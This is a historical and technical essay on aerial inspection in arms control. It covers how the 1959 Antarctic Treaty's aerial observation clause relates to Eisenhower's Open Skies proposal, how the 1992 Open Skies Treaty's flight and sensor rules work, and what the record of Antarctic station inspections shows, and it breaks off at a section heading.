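The *Index* to the State Department's published volume of documents gives a rough idea of how much argument each subject caused. It lists thirteen pages on inspection and control in Antarctica, with no separate entries for the views of individual governments. The last of those pages falls between 16 October and 3 November 1959, several weeks before the signing. Nuclear energy and nuclear explosions, which the index groups together, have separate entries for seven governments, and the references continue almost to the end of the conference. The index also lists "airspace", but on the same pages as the high seas and the treaty's zone of application, so the delegates were probably discussing where the treaty would apply, not who could fly observation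 missions.

The index is a crude measure and misses at least one later remark about inspection, but it is consistent with Menshikov's comment at lunch. Inspection had blocked every disarmament proposal between 1955 and 1958, yet it seems to have been one of the easier subjects in the Antarctic talks.

### The conference of October to December 1959

In October 1959, the *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* told the American delegates to the conference that the United States would sign only if the treaty provided "an effective right of inspection by the U.S. of all activities in Antarctica". Other essential terms included peaceful use, a freeze on claims and freedom of research. The paper also named the Soviet Union and the seven claimant states as essential parties. If any of them refused to sign, the United States should not sign either. The delegates therefore needed a right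 of inspection that the Soviet Union would accept.

The paper does not mention aircraft. It was one of fifteen in the delegation's instructions, so another may have dealt with methods of inspection. Even so, its wording shows that Washington insisted above all on being able to inspect everything, and aircraft were one way of doing so. Observers could hardly have managed without them on a continent that *The Economist*, quoted by Beck, described as half as big again as Europe. But if Moscow had objected to flights and accepted visits on the ground, the delegation would have had some room to argue that the treaty still met the paper's terms.

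The conference opened on 15 October. Reynolds recalls that delegates at first disagreed about the status of the papers from the secret meetings, and a newspaper report from Washington, *Conference on Antarctica*, described the working group's product only as ten principles. But on 16 October the full conference directed its secretary general to circulate the preparatory draft articles as an official document, according to *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation* by Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation and chaired the conference. Peaceful use went to the second of two committees, which was to start work on it on 19 October.

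The disputes that followed mostly concerned other articles. On the second day the French delegation proposed deleting a paragraph that let a country sign without recognising anyone else's claims. The Americans replied that any treaty had to contain such a provision. The delegations argued longer over nuclear explosions. Australia and Argentina jointly proposed banning peaceful nuclear explosions unless the parties had been notified and consulted first. The Soviet delegation wanted a ban without this exception. According to Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, it argued that allowing explosions after consultation would undermine the treaty's first article and "complicate the problem of inspection".

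It was unusual for a government that had treated inspection as a device for spying to argue for a stricter rule partly because observers could check it more easily. The argument had merit. Any explosion an observer detected would violate a complete ban, but under the Australian and Argentine wording the observer would also have to find out whether the country responsible had consulted the others. The final treaty prohibited all nuclear explosions in Antarctica.

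Each superpower gave something up. The United States and Britain wanted an international court to have compulsory jurisdiction over some disputes. *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959* (Hayton, 1960) reports that they failed completely, because the Soviet Union and the Latin American countries would not accept it. The Soviet Union tried and failed to widen the conference, at a time when Poland was asking for a seat. It also gave way on military personnel after long resistance, according to *Antarctic Treaty* (1960), an editorial in the Christchurch *Press*. The American memoranda do not connect any of these concessions to the aerial clause, and they do not record an objection by any government to observation flights.

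The claimant states had the most obvious grounds to object. Australia regarded almost half of Antarctica as its own, and the clause would let Soviet aircraft cross that territory at any time. Under the ordinary law of airspace, Australia could have required them to ask permission first. The freeze on claims probably made the clause easier to accept, because allowing the flights did not mean admitting that the land below belonged to nobody. The clause changed less for the two superpowers, which recognised no sovereign in Antarctica and so did not believe they needed permission to fly there. American expeditions had photographed long stretches of the coast from the air in 1947 and 1948. According to the CIA estimate of 1958, Soviet aircraft were already mapping the interior and had landed small parties 94 times in a single season.

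### Did Open Skies survive in Article VII(4)?

One argument for a connection is that the same American administration that had pressed for aerial inspection since Geneva then negotiated a treaty allowing aerial observation of all of Antarctica. The terms are similar too. The American outline of August 1955 would have let each country fly over the other as often as it liked, and Article VII(4) allows aerial observation at any time. American officials had already defended the idea for four years, so they did not need to come up with it again for Antarctica.

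People at the time also saw the treaty as a trial run for arms control inspection. In June 1960 the *Press* called its inspection system the first of its kind in the world. The newspaper added that, until recently, people had welcomed the system as a possible forerunner of disarmament machinery acceptable to both Russia and the West. Phleger told Congress that the treaty was "a precedent in disarmament, prohibition of nuclear weapons, and the law of space". He expected it to provide practical experience of inspection, and thought the United States would lose credibility if it rejected the treaty while demanding verified arms control elsewhere. The historian Ryan Musto quotes the testimony in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (2019).

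Other evidence suggests that American officials wanted to keep Antarctica and disarmament apart. In an April 1959 memorandum, Philip Farley, a State Department official who worked on disarmament, treated Antarctica as isolated from the disarmament talks. Musto finds the same view across the administration. The United States was the strongest nuclear power and did not want rules for an empty continent to bind it anywhere else, so officials were glad that the Antarctic provisions seemed unlikely to affect wider negotiations "either favorably or unfavorably". His longer study, *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019), concludes that the United States first justified arms control in Antarctica as an isolated project, but that various officials in the negotiations soon became interested in its potential elsewhere.

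These two sets of evidence conflict less than they appear to, because neither is really about where the clause came from. Farley was concerned with how an Antarctic agreement might affect other negotiations, while Phleger and the *Press* were discussing its future uses. An official could have borrowed the idea of observation flights from the Open Skies proposal and still have insisted that the result set no precedent. Someone who knew how badly aerial inspection had fared at the United Nations also had a good reason not to tell Soviet diplomats about the connection.

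In *The Antarctic System, a Laboratory for International Inspection Regimes*, Maurel (2023) argues that the drafters revived a model of inspection that governments had largely forgotten since the peace treaties of 1919, which sent Allied inspectors into Germany to supervise its disarmament. This usefully corrects accounts in which international inspection begins with Eisenhower. But the victors imposed the 1919 inspections on a defeated country, whereas the Antarctic parties gave one another the same rights. The older model can also explain the use of observers on the ground, but not why the drafters added a separate right to observe from the air.

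The Senate considered the treaty in the summer of 1960, weeks after the loss of Powers's U-2 had given senators reason to think about aerial observation. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Antarctic Treaty* (1960), the published record of its hearing on 14 June, deals mainly with American and Soviet intentions and claims. According to a news report of the hearing, also headed *Antarctic Treaty*, opponents wanted the United States to claim territory before ratifying the treaty, and several called it a "giveaway" to the Soviet Union. Neither the opponents quoted in that report nor Phleger, in the remarks that Musto quotes, mentioned the 1955 proposal. Phleger's argument about credibility comes closest, because the United States had been demanding verified arms control since Geneva.

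The committee approved the treaty unanimously on 21 June. Senator Clair Engle of California then tried to postpone the matter until January 1961, and the Senate defeated his motion by 56 votes to 29, according to Voteview's *Vote 389* (1960). The United States ratified on 18 August, and the treaty came into force on 23 June 1961.

On this evidence, it is plausible but unproven that the Antarctic clause derived from Open Skies. American negotiators had certainly been in the habit of asking for aerial inspection since 1955, but there is no sign that anyone designed the clause to rescue Eisenhower's plan. The United States may have asked for aerial observation simply because it wanted to inspect an enormous, almost roadless continent and its expeditions already travelled by air. A draft of the article naming its author, or an instruction mentioning the earlier proposal, could settle the question.

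### Why Moscow agreed

The Soviet Union had little to hide in Antarctica. It had five bases there in early 1958 and was building a sixth. In its estimate, the CIA found no evidence of Soviet military interest beyond the possible military value of the scientific data, and thought it unlikely that Moscow would use the continent for missile tests or as a base for submarines and aircraft. American aerial photographs of the bases would have shown huts, tractors and weather instruments, not the industrial targets that Moscow had feared revealing at home.

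Moscow had vetoed an inspection zone in the Arctic, which was also thinly populated, so emptiness can't be the whole explanation for its acceptance of flights over Antarctica. The important difference is that the Arctic zone included Soviet territory. Antarctica was thousands of miles from the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government had never claimed any of it, so Moscow could allow flights there without opening any part of its own country.

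Neither government had weapons in Antarctica to give up, so the old argument over whether inspection or disarmament should come first did not arise either. The ban on military activity and the right to check compliance could take effect on the same day.

The treaty also offered the Soviet Union things it wanted, including security for its expeditions. According to the CIA, all the Soviet stations stood in the sector that Australia claimed, and Moscow's best course was to claim nothing while reserving all its rights. The freeze on claims let it do that. It also prevented Australia from strengthening its legal case against the Soviet bases and the United States from claiming the large unclaimed sector. Menshikov and Daniels found at their lunch that their governments' positions on claims were much alike. John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for almost thirty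 years, considered "fear of chaos" over claims one of the main reasons for the treaty. He doubted that the negotiators had acted from altruism, and thought that the parties gained little from the treaty but that each stood to lose something without it.

The Soviet Union also wanted equal standing. The intelligence agencies predicted that Moscow would refuse anything less than equal status in Antarctica, partly for prestige. The preliminary American talks of October 1957 had included only Britain, Australia and New Zealand, so the Soviet government had grounds to fear that others would settle the continent's future without it. The treaty made the Soviet Union one of twelve original parties, with the same right to send observers and aircraft as the United States.

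Equality had practical as well as symbolic value. The exchange of flights proposed in 1955 would have favoured the United States, but in Antarctica the Soviet Union may have had slightly more to learn, because the American programme was larger, with seven stations during the International Geophysical Year, and the US Navy ran much of it. Soviet writers had warned that "western imperialists" threatened the peace of the region, while American newspapers imagined Soviet launching pads on the ice. Inspection would have been useful to both blocs if, as Beck thinks, neither much wanted to put weapons in Antarctica and each mainly wanted to keep the other from gaining an advantage there.

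Vasili Kuznetsov, the head of the Soviet delegation, credited the agreement to "favourable conditions", by which he meant scientific cooperation and better relations between East and West. Progress in the Geneva talks on nuclear testing had helped, as had Khrushchev's visit to the United States in September 1959. Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* reported that the two superpowers were for once in thorough agreement. Khrushchev's visit may have made the treaty easier to sign, but it cannot explain why Moscow accepted inspection, because Menshikov had already raised no difficulty about observers in May, four months earlier.

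All these explanations rely on American estimates, diplomats' reports and public statements, and internal Soviet papers might show a different order of importance. The comparison with the Arctic suggests that the absence of Soviet territory in Antarctica mattered most. It made the flights nearly risk-free for Moscow, while the freeze on claims and the promise of equal standing gave Moscow reasons to want the treaty as a whole.

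Soviet behaviour in the 1960s supports this reading. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 copied the Antarctic ban on military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests in almost the same words. The United States also wanted to copy the unrestricted inspection, but according to Musto, the Soviet Union argued successfully that safety required the parties to approve visits in advance and on a reciprocal basis.

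## The treaty texts compared: what each lets an observer do

The Antarctic Treaty grants the right to observe Antarctica from the air in one sentence. The Open Skies Treaty, which regulates flights over its members' own territory, has nineteen articles and twelve annexes. Much of the extra text protects the state being overflown, which was hardly needed in Antarctica.

### Article VII(4)

Britain's *Antarctic Treaty Act 1967* reproduces the whole of Article VII. Paragraph 4 permits aerial observation "at any time over any or all areas of Antarctica" by the parties that have the right to designate observers. Paragraph 1 gives that right to the parties entitled to take part in the regular meetings held under Article IX. The twelve original signatories have this entitlement permanently. A country that joined later has it only while it carries out substantial research in Antarctica, for example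 by running a station, so a state can belong to the treaty without having the right to observe from the air.

The words "at any time" exclude closed seasons, waiting periods and annual limits on the number of flights, so a station's operator cannot postpone a flight. "Any or all areas" rules out closed zones, whether around a single station or across a claimed sector, and lets one party survey the entire continent if it can afford to. The right applies only in Antarctica, so it does not cover the home ports and airfields from which expeditions leave.

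The sentence does not mention notice, sensors, escorts or the sharing of images, and each omission gives the observing party more freedom. It can carry any camera, radar or heat sensor, fly without the other country's officials aboard and keep the pictures to itself. But nobody has to provide a runway, fuel or a weather forecast, so the right is of little use to a party without aircraft or a base nearby. Other parties cannot demand copies of the pictures and may learn nothing from the flight.

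Paragraph 5 does require each party to tell the others in advance about its expeditions to and within Antarctica, its occupied stations, and any military personnel or equipment it intends to bring. A government that sent a naval aircraft would have to report the aircraft, but not where and when it would fly. A duty to announce every flight would be hard to reconcile with the words "at any time", although an observation flight is arguably an expedition that needs advance notice.

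The article also leaves unclear who must be on board. Paragraph 1 provides for observers to carry out "any inspection provided for by the present Article". Each party must choose its own nationals as observers and give their names to the other parties. Paragraph 4 uses the word "observation" and gives the right to the party itself. The more natural reading is that an ordinary aircrew may take the pictures. If aerial observation counts as a kind of inspection, however, at least one designated observer should be aboard. A cautious government can avoid the argument by including one in the crew.

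The aerial right in Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty is most useful when combined with the rights on the ground. Paragraph 2 gives designated observers complete freedom of access to all areas at any time. Paragraph 3 opens all stations, installations and equipment to them, as well as ships and aircraft at the places where they load and unload. An observer could probably have flown to a station under paragraph 2 alone, but paragraph 4 makes clear that a party may also inspect from overhead without landing. An analyst could compare aerial photographs with the stations each party has reported, find an undeclared building, and have observers go inside. The Open Skies Treaty doesn't allow this follow-up because it gives its members no right to enter buildings.

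### The negotiations of 1989 to 1992

The Soviet Union objected to flights over its territory for three decades. *Open Skies*, a study for UNIDIR (Dunay, Krasznai, Spitzer and colleagues, 2004), traces the change in position to a Stockholm conference on military exercises. For most of that conference, the Soviet delegation called aerial inspection legalised intelligence gathering. Twenty days before the conference closed in 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, arrived and accepted inspection from the air and on the ground. He had adamantly opposed on-site inspection, so the decision probably came from Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader.

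President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in a speech at Texas A&M University on 12 May 1989. His officials had first considered an agreement between the two superpowers, but the Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, persuaded him to include the allies on both sides. Bush wanted to test whether Gorbachev's policy of *glasnost*, or openness, extended to military secrets. He had not briefed the other NATO governments, and his own had worked out few details. American officials also had to consider what Soviet aircraft would see over the United States, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies estimated that they could tolerate one Warsaw Pact flight a week, given enough notice.

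The two alliances met in Ottawa in February 1990 and disagreed on every major issue. They tried again in Budapest that spring. Their foreign ministers had set aside 11 and 12 May to sign a treaty, but the delegates did not have one ready.

In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals, which gave NATO and the eastern European countries a stronger reason to want the flights. Before signing, the Soviet Union had moved about 57,300 of these weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty's inspectors could not go. Observation aircraft could go there if Moscow opened all its territory. The Soviet position softened after hardliners failed to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991. Delegates resumed work in Vienna that autumn, and their foreign ministers signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki in March 1992.

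The negotiators had argued most over aircraft, sensors, data and closed areas. The Soviet military feared that foreign aircraft would carry hidden sensors and wanted the observed country to supply the aircraft. In 1990 James Baker, the US secretary of state, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, reached a compromise. The Soviet Union would open its whole territory, and in return any observed country could insist on providing the aircraft, which became known as the taxi option. The Americans then insisted that a taxi aircraft carry every permitted type of sensor, so that the observed country could not supply one with poor equipment.

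Western governments first proposed a long list of sensors, including air samplers, magnetometers and instruments for measuring gravity. The Soviet Union was behind in sensor technology, so it would accept only cameras and a radar too coarse to show anything smaller than about ten metres, and it demanded equal access to whatever the flights recorded. NATO governments were unenthusiastic about equal access, but agreed that every treaty member could obtain copies of the images.

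Soviet negotiators also wanted to close areas for reasons of national security, and to keep aircraft at least 10,000 metres above nuclear plants, chemical works and cities. They dropped the security exclusions and a demand to fly over American bases in other countries, such as the Philippines. Those bases, which Eisenhower's offer had also left out, remained outside the agreement unless the host country was a member.

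### One flight, step by step

The *Treaty on Open Skies* prescribes almost every stage of a mission. An American flight over Russia, when both countries were members, would have gone as follows:

1. At least 72 hours before its team arrives, the United States notifies Russia and all the other members. It gives the airfield of arrival, the aircraft, the names of the team and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route.
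2. Russia replies within 24 hours and states whether it will provide the aircraft. In this example, it lets the Americans bring their own.
3. The aircraft lands at Kubinka, near Moscow, with covers over its sensors that nobody can remove from inside. Officials from both countries check the covers. The team now has 96 hours from its scheduled arrival to complete the flight.
4. Up to ten Russian inspectors search the aircraft for unauthorised equipment, for no more than eight hours. They may use X-ray and ultrasonic scanners. They may also ask for a demonstration flight of up to two hours over a test target.
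5. The Americans hand over a mission plan with the exact route and heights. Russia has four hours to accept it or propose changes, and the flight cannot begin until 24 hours after the Americans submitted the plan. If the two sides still disagree after eight hours, the Americans can go home without using up one of their permitted flights.
6. Two Russian monitors and an interpreter board the aircraft, with one more monitor for each station from which the crew controls a sensor. They may move around the aircraft, listen to the radio and watch the crew operate the sensors.
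7. The aircraft flies the agreed route and takes priority over ordinary air traffic. It may not circle a site, and the crew may not transmit any images during the flight.
8. After landing, the crew seals the film in containers in front of both sides. One country develops it while up to two officials from the other watch. If Russia arranges the processing, it has three days from the aircraft's arrival at the exit airfield. If the United States does so, it has ten days after the aircraft leaves Russia.
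9. The Americans keep the original negative, and Russia may take a complete copy. Within seven days of leaving, the United States sends all members a report of the flight, from which they can decide whether to order copies of the images.

*Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) reports that copies of the images cost other members a nominal amount. A small country can therefore obtain images of Russian bases without owning an aircraft, and the observed country can check any accusation against its own copy. But only governments receive the images, and they may use them only for the treaty's purposes. Journalists and independent researchers have no right to see them.

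Russia would have had three days' warning that a team was coming, but perhaps only one day's warning of where it would fly. Dunay and colleagues think a day is long enough to hide movable equipment, though the late announcement of the route preserves some surprise. A large building could not be hidden in that time. The ban on transmitting images stops an observing country from using a flight to aim an almost immediate attack, which partly addresses the Soviet fear in 1955 that aerial photographs would guide bombers.

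### Quotas and closed areas

Each member has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may make. A country's active quota cannot exceed its passive quota, so a government that wants to make more flights must also be willing to accept more. The quotas roughly follow country size. The treaty assigned 42 flights to the United States and another 42 to Russia and Belarus together. Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Canada, Turkey and Ukraine received 12 each, and Portugal received two.

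Another rule stops one member from using up all of another's quota. No member may fly over another more often than half its own total active quota or half the other's total passive quota, whichever is smaller. If Germany had an active quota of 12, it could make at most six flights a year over Russia and Belarus. The United States, with 42, could make at most 21. Members negotiate the actual distribution every year. In the first distribution, the United States received eight flights over Russia and Belarus, and they received four over the United States. The bargaining was difficult because almost every member wanted to fly over Russia and Ukraine.

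The treaty also limits the length of each flight. The original limit was 5,000 kilometres from Kubinka and 6,500 from Magadan, in the Russian Far East. Every country must choose its airfields so that a visiting aircraft can reach all of the country's mainland territory within the limits.

An observing party may ask to see any point in the country, within its quota and the distance limit. The observed party may restrict flights over a particular place only for flight safety, not for national security. If the planned route crosses airspace that the observed party has published as hazardous, that party must explain the danger. It can then suspend the dangerous activity or suggest a different height, route or time, but its changes may not prevent the observing party from seeing any point on its territory. When the US State Department explained the treaty to the Senate, it said four times that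 the definition of hazardous airspace did not allow closures for national security. In trial flights before the treaty took effect, crews flew over the White House and Russian missile silos.

The observed party can still prohibit a flight that breaks the treaty's own rules, for instance because the aircraft carries a forbidden sensor or the team arrives more than a day late. It must then state its reasons immediately and send all members a written explanation within seven days. The flight path must stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any country outside the treaty. This rule later caused a serious dispute, because Russia and the other members disagreed about whether two regions of Georgia were independent countries.

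### Sensor limits and how members checked them

Observation aircraft may carry four kinds of sensor, each with a limit on how much detail it can record:

- optical cameras, with a ground resolution no finer than 30 centimetres;
- video cameras with a live display, also limited to 30 centimetres;
- infrared line scanners, which record heat, limited to 50 centimetres;
- synthetic aperture radar, which builds up an image from radar echoes as the aircraft moves, limited to three metres.

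All sensors must be commercially available to every member, so no country can gain an advantage from secret technology. The aircraft may not carry equipment for intercepting radio or other electronic signals.

Under the limits, an analyst can tell a car from a lorry or a tank in a photograph, but cannot study a weapon in detail. Radar works at night and through cloud, but at a resolution of three metres it shows only large objects such as buildings and ships. Infrared images can show whether a vehicle or a factory is running. Because data centres give off heat, the infrared scanner would probably be the most useful of the four sensors for observing them. Until 2006, the treaty allowed these scanners only if both countries agreed.

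Before using a new type of aircraft, a member has to let the others examine it. The member announces the certification at least 60 days ahead and may have to receive up to 40 visiting experts, with no more than four from any one country. The experts inspect the sensors on the ground, and the host then flies the aircraft over a test target in clear daylight. If the experts cannot agree on the results, the aircraft may not make observation flights. Germany held two trial certifications, in 2000 and 2001, each with five foreign aircraft, which gave members practice before the formal certifications of 2002.

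For optical cameras, the target consists of pairs of black bars on a white background. Germany painted 19 pairs on aluminium sheets, with bars from 50 down to 6.25 centimetres wide. Each pair was about 11 per cent narrower than the last. Ten inspectors from different countries looked at the negative through a magnifier, and each named the narrowest pair he could still see as separate bars. The group discarded the highest and lowest answers and averaged the other eight.

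The inspectors used the result to calculate the minimum height at which the camera could operate. An aircraft that flies higher records less detail, so a camera that is too sharp at one height will meet the limit at a greater one. The treaty's commission in Vienna adopted this formula:

minimum height = average of H × (30 ÷ L) × (0.4 ÷ K)^0.45

H is the aircraft's height when it took a test picture, and L is the width in centimetres of the narrowest bars the inspectors could distinguish. K measures the contrast between the black and white areas of the target, from zero for no contrast to one for the maximum. The formula corrects for contrast because high-contrast bars are easier to distinguish. The average must include at least five pictures.

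Suppose a camera shows 20-centimetre bars from 2,000 metres. With a contrast of 0.4, its minimum height would be 2,000 × 30 ÷ 20, or 3,000 metres. If the contrast were 0.5, the test would make the camera look slightly better than it is, and the minimum height would fall to about 2,700 metres.

A better camera therefore has to fly higher, and in northern Europe low cloud often hides the ground from an aircraft at 3,000 metres. Spitzer lists cameras that several countries certified for flying below the cloud, including one for 1,130 metres in Russia and one for 1,210 metres in Canada and France. These cameras record no more detail than the treaty allows, but they can be useful on days when a more powerful camera would photograph only cloud.

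### Ground resolution and pixel size

The treaty's figure of 30 centimetres describes a coarser image than the same figure would by the usual measure. Article II defines ground resolution as the smallest distance between two objects that an observer can still distinguish. Specialists in aerial photography normally measure this as the combined width of a bar and the gap next to it, but the treaty's Annex D counts only the bar. A camera that just separates 30-centimetre bars with 30-centimetre gaps therefore has a ground resolution of 30 centimetres under the treaty, but 60 centimetres by the usual measure. Dunay and colleagues report that many people involved in Open Skies were disappointed to learn this.

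For a digital camera, the treaty's figure corresponds roughly to pixel size, the width of ground that one light-sensitive element records. The camera needs at least one pixel for the dark bar and another for the light gap, or the two will blur together. Pixel size is therefore not the same as ground resolution, although sellers of satellite images often quote it as if it were.

The pixel size of a camera pointing straight down depends on its height and two properties of the camera:

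pixel size on the ground = pixel pitch × height ÷ focal length

Pixel pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring elements on the camera's sensor. Focal length describes how strongly the lens magnifies a distant scene. The formula follows from similar triangles. Light from a patch of ground passes through the lens and forms a small image on the sensor, and the ratio of the patch's width to the image's width equals the ratio of the height to the focal length.

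Take a camera with a pixel pitch of 6 micrometres and a focal length of 80 millimetres. To find the height at which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, rearrange the formula and put all the lengths in metres:

height = 0.30 × 0.080 ÷ 0.000006 = 4,000 metres

At 2,000 metres, each pixel from the same camera would cover 15 centimetres of ground, which is finer than the treaty permits. At 8,000 metres, each would cover 60 centimetres. Doubling the focal length to 160 millimetres would double the minimum height to 8,000 metres. The formula leaves out haze, vibration and imperfect lenses, which blur a picture without changing its pixel size, so members also test cameras over a real target.

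By the same arithmetic, a detailed picture covers little ground. If the camera has 10,000 pixels across its sensor, it photographs a strip three kilometres wide from 4,000 metres. A flight of 5,000 kilometres would cover 15,000 square kilometres, less than a thousandth of Russia. Cameras pointing to the side can photograph ground up to the treaty's limit of 50 kilometres on either side of the aircraft, but with less detail towards the edges. With at most 42 flights a year, observing parties could examine places they already had a reason to visit much more easily than they could search the whole country for an undeclared site.

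### The three arrangements side by side

The table's terms for the 1955 proposal come from Eisenhower's speech and the American outline of that August. Boulden notes that the outline left entry points, clearance for crews and air traffic control to later talks. The negotiators of the 1992 treaty settled all three and added limits that were in neither Eisenhower's plan nor the Antarctic clause.

| | 1955 proposal | Article VII(4), 1959 | Open Skies Treaty, 1992 |
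|---|---|---|---|
| Who may observe | The United States and the Soviet Union | Parties entitled to attend the Article IX meetings | Members with an active quota |
| Area | Each other's national territory | All of Antarctica | All members' territory, but no flight path within 10 km of a non-member's border |
| Number of flights | Unlimited | Unlimited | Annual quotas |
| Notice | Left to later talks | None required for a flight | 72 hours before arrival; at least 24 hours between route plan and flight |
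| Aircraft | The observing country's own | Any | Unarmed and certified; the observed party may insist on supplying it |
| Observed party's staff aboard | A representative on every flight | None required | At least two monitors and an interpreter, if the observing party brings the aircraft |
| Sensors | Cameras, with no stated limit on detail | No limits | Four types, with limits on ground resolution |
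| Grounds for restricting a flight | Left to later talks | None stated | Flight safety or a breach of the treaty's rules |
| Images | The observing country takes them home | No duty to share | A copy for the observed party; other members may buy copies |
| Access on the ground | Observers at key points and with the armed forces | Complete access for designated observers | None |

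## Inspection records from Antarctica: how the aerial right has been used

Parties to the Antarctic Treaty have inspected one another's stations since 1963, almost always by landing and walking around them. The records include only two formal aerial observations, both by Australia over empty Russian stations.

### The first inspections

The treaty came into force in June 1961, and within four months the US Navy was worried about what foreign observers might read aboard its supply ships. Article VII let observers inspect these ships wherever the ships were loading or unloading in Antarctica. The navy had already reduced the code equipment aboard so that an observer who saw the rest would do little or no lasting damage. But at least one ship, the USS *Arneb*, still carried other classified papers, and the navy asked the State Department how to interpret the treaty.

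Owen (1961), in *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica, Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, drafted rules that would let observers examine papers only as far as necessary to establish that they were papers. American personnel would stop anyone who tried to read a secret or confidential document, and ships and stations would keep as few of these as possible. Owen sent the draft to the government's new arms control agency for comment and called the matter one of the first instances of "inspection law".

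In 1959 the United States insisted on a right to inspect everything. Once its own ships were open to inspection, it wanted to limit which papers observers could read. The limit was reasonable, since an observer can check for fortifications without reading a navy's signals. But any country could use the same rule to withhold papers describing something the treaty prohibits. Aerial observation would not have raised this problem, because observers in an aircraft could not have seen the papers.

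New Zealand made the first inspection in 1963, at the American stations at McMurdo and the South Pole, according to *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* (2024). William Muntean, a former State Department official who led an American inspection in 2020, wrote the study for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Australia and Britain also inspected American stations in 1963, so America's allies tried out the procedure on a friendly country before the United States used it to inspect Soviet stations.

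The American inspections followed in January 1964. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* lists two teams, one for the Argentine, Chilean and British stations and another, with an interpreter, for the French, New Zealand and Soviet ones. The Press reported in *Antarctic Inspectors* (1964) that the second team had returned to McMurdo from the Soviet bases at Vostok and Mirny by 18 January. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had instructed the inspectors to bear in mind that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative. The United States published their findings. Muntean thinks Washington wanted to show Moscow that inspection did not have to be hostile, in the hope of later arms control agreements.

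The United States replaced its observers in 1966. The new list included a specialist in missile and rocket design and a parasitologist, according to The Press' *New U.S. Observers For Antarctica* (1966). American officials said at the time that inspectors had found no irregularities and that they expected none.

The Soviet Union was less willing to use the right, probably because it opposed inspection elsewhere. Russia joined the United States for two inspections in 2012.

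### How many inspections, and how many flights

Published totals differ widely because some sources count missions and others count the places inspectors visited. The Antarctic Treaty Secretariat had counted 60 missions by February 2020. *Participación argentina en inspecciones antárticas* (Conde Garrido, 2023) uses the Secretariat's database to calculate that these missions made 335 visits to stations. That figure excludes ships, refuges, historic sites and protected areas.

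*The utility of inspections* (Harding, Strachan and Innes, 2016) reports 386 inspections since 1962. This figure is far too high for missions, so it almost certainly counts each site separately and includes ships and protected areas. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, evidently counts the same way, since it reports 11 inspections for the summer of 2019–20, when one Australian mission visited six stations and one American mission visited five sites.

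In December 2023 Australia inspected two more stations and a French supply ship, bringing the number of missions to at least 61. If the total of 386 counts sites, adding the known later visits brings it to a little over 400. Neither total is exact. Australia's own publications, for example, differ by one on how many missions the country has carried out.

The Australian Antarctic Division, the government agency that runs Australia's expeditions, lists two aerial observations among its past inspections. Australian observers flew over Molodezhnaya in January 2010 and Leningradskaya in January 2011. Other countries may also have made aerial observations, because Conde Garrido's totals do not separate flights from ground visits. But Press, a former director of the Division, and McGee confirm in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (2026) that the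 great majority of inspections have been on the ground. The two known flights make up about half of one per cent of all site visits.

Ground inspections are also unevenly spread. The United States, Britain and Australia made just over 70 per cent of the station visits, and six of the 29 countries entitled to inspect had never done so when Conde Garrido was writing. The six most visited stations are all in the South Shetland Islands, the easiest part of Antarctica to reach. Inspectors had been to the most visited, Russia's Bellingshausen station, 15 times. They had never inspected three of Argentina's 13 bases.

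### Molodezhnaya in 2010 and 2020

Molodezhnaya is on the coast of East Antarctica, about 800 kilometres west of Australia's Mawson station. The Soviet Union founded it in 1962 and developed it into its largest Antarctic base. American inspectors visited in 1967 and 1983. The station closed in the 1990s, and since 2006 a small Russian team has returned in some summers to secure or dismantle what is left.

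The Australians who set out in January 2010 could not land because the snow runway was unusable, and nobody was at the station to receive them. They inspected it from their C-212, a small turboprop. The crew lowered the rear ramp and made several slow, low passes while the inspectors, in safety harnesses, looked out and took photographs. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia makes flying inspections* (2010), snow covered much of the site, which made it difficult to reach firm conclusions about the station's condition or Russia's compliance with the treaty. Australia gave Russia a full set of the photographs, although Article VII did not require it to.

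Ten years later, on 25 January 2020, four Australian observers landed at Molodezhnaya in a larger aircraft on skis. They stayed for more than a week, partly because of bad weather. This was the first ground inspection of the station since 1983. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* describes a site of about four kilometres by three, with around 60 buildings, several antenna arrays and 15 fuel tanks that the inspectors estimated could each hold more than a million litres. The site also had a complex for assembling, launching and tracking research rockets.

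An aircraft crew could have photographed most of these things on a clear day with less snow. The observers on the ground also learned things that no photograph would have told them:

- The seven people at the station were a leader, three drivers, two mechanics and a cook, with no scientists among them.
- Many of the intact buildings still held old scientific and technical equipment.
- A large fuel tank near the shore had burst and had oily sludge in the bottom. The Russians explained that a flash flood from a lake had damaged it.
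- Staff emptied the station's sewage tanks into the sea.

The inspectors concluded that the station and its activities were consistent with the ban on military use, a judgement that the 2010 team had not felt able to make. They also reported that their visit confirmed and expanded on the findings from the air. The flight had revealed the environmental problems in outline, but not their severity or what the buildings contained.

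Even on foot, the inspectors could not enter every building, because some were locked and others were unsafe. They could not reach most of the large tanks, and could not tell whether the ones they reached still held fuel residue. At an empty station, a ground visit may reveal little more than a flight. When Australian observers reached Germany's Gondwana station in 2011, they found it closed for the season and could inspect only the outside.

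Inspectors also depend on what their hosts tell them. In January 2020, staff at South Korea's Jang Bogo station told the Australian team that no military personnel supported the station's work. American inspectors found military personnel there that same summer. This does not show that anyone lied, since the treaty allows military personnel for peaceful purposes and they may have arrived between the two visits. An aerial photograph could not have settled the matter either.

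### Why states seldom use the aerial right

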